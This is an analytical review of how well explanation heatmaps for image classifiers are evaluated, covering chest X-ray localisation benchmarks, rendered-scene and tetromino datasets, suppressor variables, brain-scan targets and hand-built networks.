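XRAI, the method with the best mask scores, failed the test of whether its maps depend on what the classifier has learned. After Arun and colleagues randomised all the classifier's weights, XRAI's pneumothorax maps still had a similarity of 0.814 to the originals, higher than the 0.631 between maps of different X-rays. The test may have put XRAI at a disadvantage, since XRAI takes its regions from the X-ray, which randomising the weights doesn't change. Grad-CAM passed, but only narrowly on pneumothorax, with a similarity of 0.430 against 0.435.

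Treating low repeatability as a fault is harder to justify. If two classifiers rely on different pixels, faithful maps of them should differ. The average mask would get a perfect score on repeatability without explaining anything. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations need not agree, but consider some stability desirable. Their upper baseline is also unfair to the explanation methods. Two U-Nets had a similarity of 0.976, but both had learned to reproduce the same human masks, whereas the classifiers had not been trained to agree on where the evidence was.

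Arun and colleagues also computed mask scores for the random networks, which had an AUC of 0.5. Comparing these with the trained networks' scores is the most informative part of the study for separating faults in the methods from faults in the classifier. On pneumonia, the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, XRAI and guided Grad-CAM scored higher on the trained network than on the random one. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation showed no significant difference, and the two smoothed methods scored higher on the random network.

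This makes it difficult to blame the classifier for the smoothed methods' low scores. The gains of the other four methods suggest that training had made the classifier rely more on the marked region, a change the smoothed maps did not show. If the other four methods' maps were wrong instead, the fault would still lie with explanation methods.

### Two readings and who needs to choose between them

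On the first reading, the heatmaps are unreliable. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* presented the results of Saporta and colleagues this way. It described the study as a test of how reliably the seven methods identify disease and concluded that the methods may not be ready for use. On the second reading, the heatmaps are broadly right, and the classifiers don't rely on the regions that radiologists mark.

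Saporta and colleagues' own account is more careful than the publicity. They imagine two classifiers with perfect AUC, only one of which uses the relevant region, and pair each with a good and a bad explanation method. Three of the four pairs can produce a low score, and only the good classifier with the good method should not. They consider a good classifier with a bad method the worst case, because people would reject a classifier that works properly. They say they can't tell which fault they found, but still conclude that nobody should use these methods to judge whether a classifier relies on the right region. That is sensible advice while the cause is unknown. But if the classifiers were at fault and the methods were good, the heatmaps would be correctly showing that the classifiers relied on the wrong regions.

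Faults in the explanation method are often confused with faults in the classifier. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, warns that heatmaps can be unstable and sensitive to preprocessing, and that they may highlight regions that merely correlate with the label. Instability is usually a problem with the method, but a heatmap that highlights merely correlated regions may correctly show what a bad classifier relies on.

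A clinician can often ignore whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault. Suppose a hospital wants to show doctors a heatmap with each diagnosis, so that they can check whether the diagnosis is based on the right part of the image. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of limb X-rays, gave clinicians heatmaps for this purpose. If the method is at fault, the check is worthless, and doctors may reject correct diagnoses because the heatmap highlights the wrong area. If the classifier is at fault, the check works, but it keeps revealing diagnoses that may fail on other patients. The hospital has reason to reject the pipeline in both cases, although it could keep the classifier and drop the heatmap if the method is at fault.

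Arun and colleagues mainly recommend locating disease with a network trained to segment or detect it. That advice also holds whether the explanation methods or the classifiers are at fault.

A researcher choosing an explanation method has to decide whether a low score is the fault of the method or the classifier, because the two problems need different fixes. A classifier might recognise a pneumothorax by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map then highlights the tube, much of which lies outside the mask, and gets a low score. If the researcher blames the method and switches to one with a higher score, the new heatmaps will look better but will no longer show that the classifier relies on the tube. The researcher should have changed the training data instead. If the method is at fault, collecting new data would waste money.

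### Evidence about the classifiers

The most direct evidence for the second reading comes from a mammogram experiment that used no heatmaps. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, asked seven radiologists to mark up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image from 120 exams. They then blurred the images inside these regions, outside them, or everywhere, and measured how well the classifiers could still separate malignant cases from the rest.

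For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring only the outside hurt the classifiers about as much as blurring the whole image, and blurring only the inside hurt them less. In a larger test with 720 exams, blurring the whole image hardly affected ten radiologists' ability to recognise these lesions, but it made the classifiers worse. Makino and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use fine detail that radiologists ignore, and that most of it lies outside the regions radiologists find suspicious. A faithful map of such a classifier would therefore place some of its attribution outside the mask.

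The result was different for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer. Blurring worsened the performance of both the radiologists and the classifiers, so Makino and colleagues couldn't say whether the two used different features. Mildly blurring only the marked regions had about the same effect as mildly blurring the whole image, which suggests that the classifiers relied mainly on those regions for the finest detail.

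The soft-tissue result has a few weaknesses. The classifiers had not been trained on blurred mammograms. When Makino and colleagues trained new classifiers on blurred images, they separated the soft-tissue cases about as well as classifiers trained and tested on sharp ones. Much of the drop in performance may therefore have come from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than the loss of useful evidence. The area outside the marked regions is also usually much larger than the area inside, so blurring it changes more of the image. And blurring removes only fine detail, so the classifiers may still have relied on the lesion's coarse shape. The experiment is good evidence that the classifiers are sensitive to pixels outside the radiologists' regions, but not that they ignore the lesions.

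For chest X-rays, the evidence consists mainly of shortcuts that classifiers are known to take. *MedicalPatchNet* describes work by Zech and colleagues in which a pneumonia classifier sometimes relied on the metal "L" or "R" marking the patient's left or right side. It also describes networks studied by DeGrave and colleagues that recognised COVID-19 partly from these markers or from bright areas at the image border. These pixels are far from the area a radiologist would outline as disease.

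Other shortcuts are less obviously absurd. Arun and colleagues concede that their classifiers may have used chest tubes to recognise pneumothorax. Pneumonia classifiers could use low lung volumes or signs of a portable X-ray machine, since both suggest the patient is already in hospital. Arun and colleagues did not test whether theirs did.

Such cases show that accurate X-ray classifiers can rely on the wrong pixels, but not how much of the gap in either benchmark comes from this. If a classifier used a marker in 5% of its images, that would be worrying for a hospital, but it would explain very little of a 29% gap in hit rate.

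### A classifier that comes with its own map

The 2026 study behind *MedicalPatchNet* comes closer to separating the two causes, because its classifier has a map that follows from how it computes its answer. The network cuts an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches, scores each patch without seeing the others, and averages the scores:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) ÷ 64.

Here zᵢ is the score of patch i for one disease, and Z is the score for the whole X-ray before it is converted to a probability. The patch scores are the attribution map, so at the level of patches the map is always faithful to the classifier. The classifier's AUC on the ten CheXlocalize findings was 0.907, against 0.908 for EfficientNetV2-S, an ordinary network with the same internal design that saw the whole image at once.

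The researchers also made a second version of the map, in which they multiplied the patch scores by the predicted probability of the disease. The table compares the hit rates of both versions with those of Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and of Saporta and colleagues' radiologists.

| Finding | Patch scores | Patch scores × probability | Grad-CAM on EfficientNetV2-S | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
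| Lung opacity | 0.395 | 0.493 | 0.424 | 0.559 |
| Atelectasis | 0.389 | 0.490 | 0.406 | 0.870 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Consolidation | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.510 |
| Edema | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.320 | 0.419 | 0.392 | 0.957 |
| Lung lesion | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.308 | 0.718 |
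| Pneumothorax | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

A map that follows directly from the classifier's sum still scored 0.33 below the radiologists. Picking the better version for each finding after seeing the results would raise the average only to about 0.55. An unfaithful explanation method can't account for most of this gap, so much of the low score probably comes from the parts of the image the classifier relies on, at least for this network.

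The map is not quite exact in practice. Multiplying every patch score in an image by the same probability can't move the peak, yet the two versions have very different hit rates, presumably because of how the researchers smooth their maps. They shift the X-ray, compute a map for each position and average the results. Each shifted copy has its own probability, so the smoothed map blends many predictions. A peak can also land in the correct patch but just outside a small lesion.

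For an enlarged heart, the low score may not be the fault of either the explanation method or the classifier. In their instructions, Saporta and colleagues treated the centre of the heart as its most representative point, and the radiologists' points fell inside the outline 97% of the time. But the centre of a large heart looks much like the centre of a normal one. *MedicalPatchNet* notes that heatmaps tend to highlight the edges, where the difference shows, and a peak on the edge can easily fall just outside the outline.

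The patch map and Grad-CAM describe different networks, so their averages of 0.485 and 0.376 don't show that the patch map explains classifiers better. The researchers warn against ranking explanation methods by hit rate, using the example of an imaginary fracture classifier that relies only on the "L" and "R" markers. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* also compares maps from different networks, using three-dimensional scans. A radiologist judged that none of 150 Grad-CAM maps pointed to the core of the lesion, but these maps came from a ResNet and the competing attention maps from a transformer.

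Comparing the two chest X-ray studies comes closer to changing only the classifier, since both tested Grad-CAM on the same ten findings with the same masks. Grad-CAM averaged about 0.57 on Saporta and colleagues' DenseNet-121 and 0.376 on EfficientNetV2-S. For an enlarged heart, it scored 0.903 in the first version of Saporta and colleagues' analysis and 0.376 on EfficientNetV2-S. But Saporta and colleagues averaged their maps over an ensemble of networks, which may account for part of the difference, since they found that a single network had a lower hit rate on six of the ten findings.

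Researchers could also use the patch network to measure Grad-CAM's error without a radiologist's outlines, by applying Grad-CAM to that network and comparing the result with the patch scores from a single pass. The answer would hold only for this unusual network, which can't combine evidence from distant parts of the chest. But it could help explain why the patch scores hit support devices in 67% of cases, while Grad-CAM on the ordinary network hit them in only 27%. If Grad-CAM also missed the devices when applied to the patch network, its coarse heatmap would be the likely cause.

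## Can synthetic images supply the right mask?

A radiologist's outline doesn't show whether the pixels outside it also help predict the label. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by generating the images themselves. A program draws each scene, computes the label from it, and saves the pixels that determine the label as the mask. The background then contains a shortcut only if the programmer put one there, deliberately or by accident.

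### Questions about rendered shapes

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI on this principle, using the software behind CLEVR, an older collection of rendered scenes and questions. Each scene shows 3 to 10 simple solids at random positions on a plain grey surface, which carries no information about the answers. The solids differ in shape, colour, material and size. The classifier receives a picture and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and chooses among 28 answers.

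Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures and two sets of questions about them. Each of the 39,761 simple questions is about one property of one object, and that object's pixels form the mask. The mask covers 428 of the 128 × 128 pixels on average, so the chance level for mass accuracy is about 0.026.

The 100,000 complex questions also involve counting, comparison and spatial relations, and the right mask for them is debatable. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the mask could be the cube alone or the cube and everything to its left. It could also include the other grey objects that a step-by-step search for the cube would pass through. Arras and colleagues made all three kinds of mask. So even complete information about a scene doesn't always determine one correct mask.

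They trained a Relation Network, which combines the question with every pair of locations in a small grid of image features. It correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones. The table gives mass accuracy for simple questions that the network answered correctly. "Very confident" means a probability above 0.99999, and a large target has more than 1,000 pixels. The last column counts attribution on any object in the scene.

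| Method | All | Very confident | Large target | Colour questions | Any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

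LRP's 0.85 is better evidence than the same score on photographs would be. A program that highlighted every object equally, whatever the question, would put only about a sixth of its attribution on the target. The question can affect the map only through the network, so it is hard to see how LRP could score 0.85 unless the network processed the target differently from the other objects.

The order of the methods is much the same on the complex questions. With the strictest mask, LRP scores 0.82, Integrated Gradients 0.67 and the plain gradient 0.45. Arras and colleagues left counting questions out of this comparison because the network's accuracy was as low as 72% on some types.

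### Confidence, size and tuning

Keeping only the very confident answers raises LRP's score from 0.85 to 0.90, although the method is the same. Arras and colleagues conclude that the score also reflects the classifier's confidence and the difficulty of the question. They suggest that a less confident network may use evidence from several objects, in which case even a perfect explanation method would score below 1.

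For some methods, target size matters more than confidence. The plain gradient scores well below Integrated Gradients overall (0.49 versus 0.71) but slightly above it on large targets (0.82 versus 0.80). Chance level is higher for large targets, at 0.06 or more, but that explains little of the plain gradient's rise from 0.49 to 0.82.

Grad-CAM probably scores so low because its resolution is too coarse. The network's last convolutional layer is a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers about 330 pixels of the image, while objects labeled small in CLEVR cover 189 pixels on average. On large targets, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, about the same as the plain gradient's.

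For each of these scores, Arras and colleagues tried several variants and settings of the method on the benchmark itself and reported the one that agreed best with the masks. This tuning made a large difference. Integrated Gradients scores 0.71 with a baseline picture in the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. The benchmark has so many questions that the tuning can't have exploited much random variation. But somebody explaining an X-ray classifier has no mask of this kind to tune against, and with default settings may get much worse maps than those scored in the table.

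### Does the network rely on the right object?

The masks are correct for the network only if the network bases its answer on the object in the question. Arras and colleagues tested this assumption with questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. If the network relied on other parts of the scene for the other questions, scores should be clearly higher for colour questions. The scores hardly changed, with the three best methods gaining at most 0.02, and Arras and colleagues took this as support for their masks.

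This check is a bit circular because it uses heatmaps to validate a benchmark for heatmaps. The network's accuracy is better evidence that it uses the target. The generator assigns colours at random, so the rest of the scene gives almost no information about the target's colour, and a network that ignored the target could not answer nearly all the colour questions correctly.

That argument shows that the network uses the target, but not that it uses nothing else. To find the tiny cyan sphere, it may have to rule out the other spheres, and its architecture compares locations in pairs. Integrated Gradients puts 0.97 of its attribution on objects, with 0.71 on the target and 0.26 on the others. That 0.26 could be an error by the method or a correct account of how the network finds its target. Arras and colleagues also mention shadows, which lie outside the masks but might help the network recognise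 a shape. Changing one object at a time and recording the network's answers would help to settle such cases. Rendering makes such changes easy, and FunnyBirds, a collection of rendered birds with removable parts, was designed for them.

Two of the network's mistakes show how much the score depends on the classifier. Asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and every explanation method scored 0.0. The maps suggest that it had picked out a small brown cylinder instead. In another picture, it called a small red ball brown, and LRP scored 0.88, apparently because the network had found the right object but got its colour wrong. Arras and colleagues therefore exclude wrong answers from the evaluation. But a network can also reach the right answer from the wrong object, especially when the question is about material or size, which have only two possible values each.

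### An input that carries only noise

A generator determines which pixels carry information about the label, but a trained network may use a different set. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) points out that the network may need fewer of those pixels. It may also use the suppressor variables that Samek and colleagues mentioned, which are uninformative by themselves.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with only two inputs. Let s be the signal, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let d be noise unrelated to the class. The inputs are

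x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The second input is pure noise, but the best linear classifier subtracts it from the first, which recovers the signal exactly:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s.

To see how much the second input helps, suppose the classes are equally common and d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both inputs | 100% |
| x₁ alone | 69% |
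| x₂ alone | 50% |

The plain gradient of f is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. A faithful map must mark x₂, because changing it changes the class score as much as changing x₁ does. But a mask of label-related inputs contains only x₁. If the map takes the absolute value of the gradient, its mass accuracy is 0.5, the chance level for one input out of two.

Many studies keep only positive attributions, which makes the result almost arbitrary. One example is the gradient multiplied by the input, which for this classifier equals Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. If s = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and the attributions are 3 and −2. Only x₁ has a positive attribution, so the mass accuracy is 1. If s = 1 and d = −2, the classifier, method and class score are the same, but the inputs are −1 and −2, the attributions are −1 and 2, and the mass accuracy is 0.

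Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, analyse a more general version in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. If c is the correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

w₂ ÷ w₁ = −c·σ₁ ÷ σ₂.

With the variances from their illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, a noise correlation of 0.8 would give the uninformative input slightly more weight than the informative one. The ratio of the uninformative input's weight to the informative one's grows without limit as σ₂ shrinks. If the noise is uncorrelated, the uninformative input gets zero weight.

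Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the object of interest could act as suppressors in images. An X-ray classifier might similarly use a patch of background to estimate the brightness of the whole image and correct its reading of the lung. The patch contains no information about the disease, and no radiologist would outline it.

### Tetrominoes and edge detectors

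*XAI-TRIS*, by Clark, Wilming and Haufe, tests explanation methods on images where suppressors can arise. The label depends on tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, and the shapes' pixels form the mask. The generator either adds a shape to a background or uses it to dim the background. The background is independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise or a photograph.

Smoothing creates the suppressors because it makes neighbouring pixels share some of their noise. A pixel just outside the shape then indicates how bright the background is beneath the shape, and a classifier can subtract this estimate, as in the example with two inputs. Clark, Wilming and Haufe therefore expected explanation methods to score lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise.

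They compared 16 explanation methods with baselines that take no input from the classifier. These included a random map and edge detectors such as the Laplace filter, which marks places where brightness changes abruptly. In some settings, the Laplace filter beat nearly all 16 methods.

This is a damaging result for anyone who wants to use these methods to find the informative pixels, because a filter that has never seen the classifier does the job better. It says less about faithfulness. The Laplace filter does well because a tetromino has sharp edges, and it would draw the same map for an untrained network. If the classifier does use pixels next to the shape to cancel noise, a faithful method has to mark them and will lose to the filter. A lower score on smoothed noise could thus mean that a method is working properly. To rule that out, researchers would need to know which pixels each trained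 classifier uses, and the generator doesn't supply this. (Another approach is to build networks in which some inputs are disconnected.)

### Explaining the classifier or explaining the data

Haufe and colleagues see the suppressor problem as a symptom of how rarely the developers of explanation methods state what a correct explanation would be. Developers often define importance as whatever their algorithm computes, so nobody can prove the algorithm wrong. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design methods and test them on data with known answers. Until then, they consider it premature to work on making explanations more faithful, more stable or closer to human judgement.

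Earlier proposals require, at a minimum, that an important feature be statistically associated with the label. Many popular methods fail this standard. Proofs summarised by Haufe and colleagues show that the plain gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME can all give importance to suppressors. Tests that remove pixels and measure the classifier's performance don't reveal the problem. In the example, removing x₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%, so a map that marks x₂ looks faithful.

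One can reply that explaining a classifier differs from explaining the data. The classifier depends on x₂, so a map of the classifier should show it. The lack of association between x₂ and the label is a fact about the data, and one can't infer it from the classifier's weights alone.

Haufe and colleagues dispute what "depend" means here. In the data, x₂ never changes without x₁ also changing, because both contain the same noise. If the noise goes up by 1, both inputs go up by 1 and the class score does not change. Changing x₂ alone produces a combination that never occurs in the data, and Haufe and colleagues doubt that the classifier's response to it helps us understand the classifier.

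But such combinations can occur once the classifier is in use. Suppose a new scanner produces independent noise in the two inputs, each with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier still subtracts x₂, which now adds noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy falls to 64%. A classifier that ignored x₂ would have stayed at 69%. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier will stay accurate on a new scanner therefore needs a map that marks x₂.

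A biologist looking for tissue related to a disease needs a map that leaves x₂ out. Haufe and colleagues are right that a heatmap doesn't distinguish the two cases, and that people often read it as an answer to the biologist's question. In their example, a high attribution to a protected attribute such as gender might mean that the classifier bases its prediction on gender, or only that it removes gender-related variation from other inputs.

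Association with the label is also hard to apply as a criterion. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), one of the analyses behind the argument, examines each input separately in a linear setting, and acknowledges both limits. If x₂ contained a small trace of the signal, it would be unclear how much importance it should get. Interactions between inputs are harder still. If an image belongs to class A whenever two lamps are both on or both off, and each lamp is independently on half the time, neither lamp alone has any association with the class. A criterion that considers one input at a time would exclude both lamps, although together they determine the class.

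### Real brains with a known target

Rendered solids and tetrominoes look nothing like medical images. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) kept real images and changed what the network had to predict. It used about 45,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study that also provides measurements of many brain regions, such as the volume of the hippocampus.

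The raw measurements would not have worked as targets. Brain regions tend to grow and shrink together with head size and age, so a network could estimate the hippocampus from the fluid-filled ventricles, which are easier to see. A map that highlighted the ventricles might then be correct. Siegel and colleagues removed this shared variation in three steps:

1. They collected 99 measurements of structures deep in the brain, or 444 for targets in the cortex, and left out those of the target region.
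2. They summarised these measurements in principal components, the main patterns in which they vary together.
3. They predicted the target measurement from the leading components and kept only the part the prediction missed.

This remainder became the new target. The researchers chose the number of components, which ranged from 15 to 425, by eye from maps of where the scans correlated with the remainder.

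To check that the information was in the target region, they erased that region from the scans and trained new networks. For nine of the ten targets, the share of variance the network could predict had ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 and fell to at most 0.04. For the tenth, the brain stem, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31.

They then scored explanations of networks trained on the full scans. A false positive in the table is a map with strong attribution more than 2 cm from the target region. A hit means the target was among the three highest-ranked regions. The LRP column shows results for one of four sets of LRP rules, and the other three had false positive rates ranging from 0.08 to 0.98.

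| Target | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate, volume | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Putamen, intensity | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

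Siegel and colleagues say that any attribution outside the target region can now count as a failure of the explanation method. They are more cautious in their supplement, because the correction introduces suppressors. The new target is roughly the size of a region relative to the rest of the brain, so a network has to measure the region and subtract the size predicted from the other regions. Those other regions act as the suppressor x₂. The erasure test can't detect that the network uses them, since x₂ is useless without x₁.

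They reply that suppressors are a technical detail, and that in medicine a map should prioritize regions directly related to the target. Stefan Haufe, one of the co-authors, takes a similar position in his other paper. But this reply changes the question from which pixels the network uses to which pixels are related to the target.

LRP's false positives are probably still mostly errors. SmoothGrad produced very few on the same networks, although a gradient method should also respond to suppressors. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Siegel and colleagues kept only the highest 1% of values in each map. If the network estimated overall brain size from faint evidence all over the scan, this cutoff could have removed SmoothGrad's response to that evidence.

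It is also unclear how precisely the signal is located, because the study gives the margin around the erased region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If it was 20 mm, the network could be using nearby tissue, and mass accuracy, which allows a margin of only 2 mm, would be too strict. The false positive rate avoids this problem because it excludes everything within 20 mm.

Grad-CAM's failures are harder to excuse. It almost never ranked the putamen or the short insular gyrus among the top three regions, although the network had no other source of information about them. Its coarse maps could be a cause, but finer grids from earlier layers didn't fix the problem across the targets.

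Siegel and colleagues also ran the methods on 7,769 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, and the ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM scoring well and SmoothGrad doing worse. They conclude that LRP and Grad-CAM suit photographs but not brain scans. This may be true, but the photographs' backgrounds still contain information the classifier could use, so a low score could reflect either the explanation method or the classifier.

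CLEVR-XAI gives better evidence that rankings depend on the kind of image, because its backgrounds are uninformative. LRP ranked first on its images, well ahead of SmoothGrad, even though it used nearly the same rules that produced the false positives in the table.

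## Can a classifier be made to use known pixels?

Siegel and colleagues could show that a brain region held the information their networks needed, but not that the networks used only that region. Any benchmark that controls only the images has the same limitation. To overcome it, researchers must also control the network. They can cut the connections from some pixels to the class score, or even set every weight by hand. An easier option is to plant a signal in the training images and make sure that the network needs it.

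### Four photographs in a grid

GridPG, short for Grid Pointing Game, replaces the outline of an object with the borders of a whole photograph. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, took ImageNet photographs that a network classified with at least 99% confidence. They joined four of them, each from a different class, into a grid of two by two. The network processes the whole grid at once, and the explanation method explains the score for one of the four classes. The localisation score for cell i is

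Lᵢ = (positive attribution in cell i) ÷ (positive attribution in all cells).

This is mass accuracy with a grid cell as the mask. A uniform map scores 1/n² on an n-by-n grid, so the chance level is always 0.25 on the 2-by-2 grid used here. Grids also avoid penalising an explanation for highlighting a shortcut the network uses. If the network recognises sheep by the grass, the grass is in the sheep's cell and counts as correct.

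But every cell can influence every score. One of the grids contains two dogs of different breeds, and occlusion marks both when it explains the score for the first breed. Rao and colleagues chose confidently classified photographs to avoid such overlaps, but two breeds can share ears and fur even if the network never confuses them. A low GridPG score can therefore still be the fault of either the method or the classifier. (The score also depends on the training loss of the last layer, as Gairola and colleagues found.)

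### Cutting the connections

DiFull, for "fully disconnected", removes this doubt by changing the network. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classification layers. The score for the top-left class then depends only on the top-left photograph, so attribution to any other cell is certainly wrong. Rao and colleagues also put a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right cell. A method that marks anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it, will mark both.

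DiPart separates only the classification layers, and the whole grid goes through the convolutional layers together. Pixels just across a border can still affect the score, because each position in a late layer responds to a patch of the picture that may extend into the next cell. DiPart is closer to an ordinary network than DiFull is, and the results on the two hardly differ.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient are near perfect on DiFull but do poorly at the input layer on GridPG, where positive attribution is nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. The DiFull result is weak evidence for these methods because a pixel with no connection to the class score has a gradient of exactly zero. They would pass even if their values inside the correct cell were pure noise. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't be used to evaluate attributions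 inside the correct cell.

Grad-CAM wrongly marks the disconnected copy of the class. Suppose one of the small grids of responses that Grad-CAM combines responds to dog ears with a value of 1 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the other two. The gradient of the top-left score is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this gradient to 0.25 and multiplies all the responses by it, so both dogs get 0.25 and the localisation score is 0.5. Multiplying gradient and response cell by cell would give the top-left dog 1 and the bottom-right dog 0, which is a perfect score. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, avoids the error.

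Grad-CAM need not fail this way on ordinary networks. In an ordinary ResNet, the last convolutional layer feeds into an average over all positions, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses no information. The error occurs only when the network treats positions differently, as DiFull is built to do.

LRP has a different problem. In a follow-up with seven networks, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that LRP did best on GridPG, even at the input layer, but only with rules that favour positive contributions. They warn that such rules can give high attribution to pixels with no influence at all. A network with two inputs is enough to show how:

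h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₂, f = h₁ − h₂ = x₁.

The second input, x₂, has no effect on f. But if both inputs are 1, a rule that follows only positive contributions passes the whole score to h₁, which divides it equally between the inputs, so x₂ gets half. A rule that also follows negative contributions passes 2 to h₁ and −1 to h₂, and the amounts that reach x₂ cancel out. LRP passed DiFull on the networks in the study, but Rao and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be good.

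### Explaining the same layer

Comparisons between Grad-CAM and gradient methods usually mix two tasks. Grad-CAM explains the score in terms of the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients normally explains it in terms of the input pixels. Grad-CAM's task is easier because the network has mostly located the objects by the last convolutional layer.

Rao and colleagues compared explanation methods fairly by splitting the network in two. They treated everything before a chosen layer as preprocessing and applied each method only to the rest. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient localised about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG. At the input layer, Grad-CAM's median score was below that of a uniform map. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from the layer it is applied to, not from the method itself.

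Blurring has a similar effect. On VGG11, a small convolutional network, a heavily blurred Integrated Gradients map of the input beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same grids, and with a moderately wide blur the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80. GridPG penalises blur only lightly because each cell is 224 pixels wide. A small tumour would be a much harder target for a blurred map.

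Blurring Input × Gradient improved its score on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers and is absent from VGG11. When they added it to VGG11, blurring no longer helped. So even on grids, a method's score can depend on an architectural detail that has little to do with where the evidence lies.

### Setting the weights by hand

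A more radical way to know what a network uses is to write it like a program, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did in *AttributionLab*. They first showed why training on designed images isn't enough, by training a network on two pictures, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both pictures correctly, even when given only the edge shapes, but its accuracy fell to 50% when it was given only the central ones. Two pictures are little evidence of how often this happens, but they show that a network can ignore features its designers meant it to use.

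In their hand-built networks, the basic part is a detector for a whole number. With ReLU, the standard operation that replaces negative values with zero,

I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x) is therefore 1 only when x equals N. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, recognise an exact colour. Further layers count the pixels.

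One network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white picture and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. The mask consists of the white pixels. Another network reports which of several listed colours covers the most pixels. Pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, pixels of the other listed colours count against it, and the background has no effect. To imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar input, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any unlisted colour and disturb the count at random.

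They evaluated maps with an F1 score that combines mass accuracy, computed on absolute values, with how much of the mask the map covers. The table ranks the methods from best (1) to worst.

| Method | White pixels | Winning colour, with disturbance | Winning colour, without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 3 | 6 |
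| Occlusion | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Extremal perturbations | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Information bottleneck | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| LIME | – | 1 | 1 |

DeepSHAP is related to DeepLIFT. The information bottleneck method adds noise inside the network to find the regions the prediction depends on. The top three methods on white pixels were all close to the best possible score, so their order means little.

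The last two columns differ in their masks as well as in the disturbance. The middle column's mask includes only the pixels that support the answer, while the last column's also includes those that count against it. The information bottleneck method marks only supporting pixels, which probably explains most of its fall from second place to last. Even when researchers know the network's function completely, the ranking depends on which of its inputs they include in the mask.

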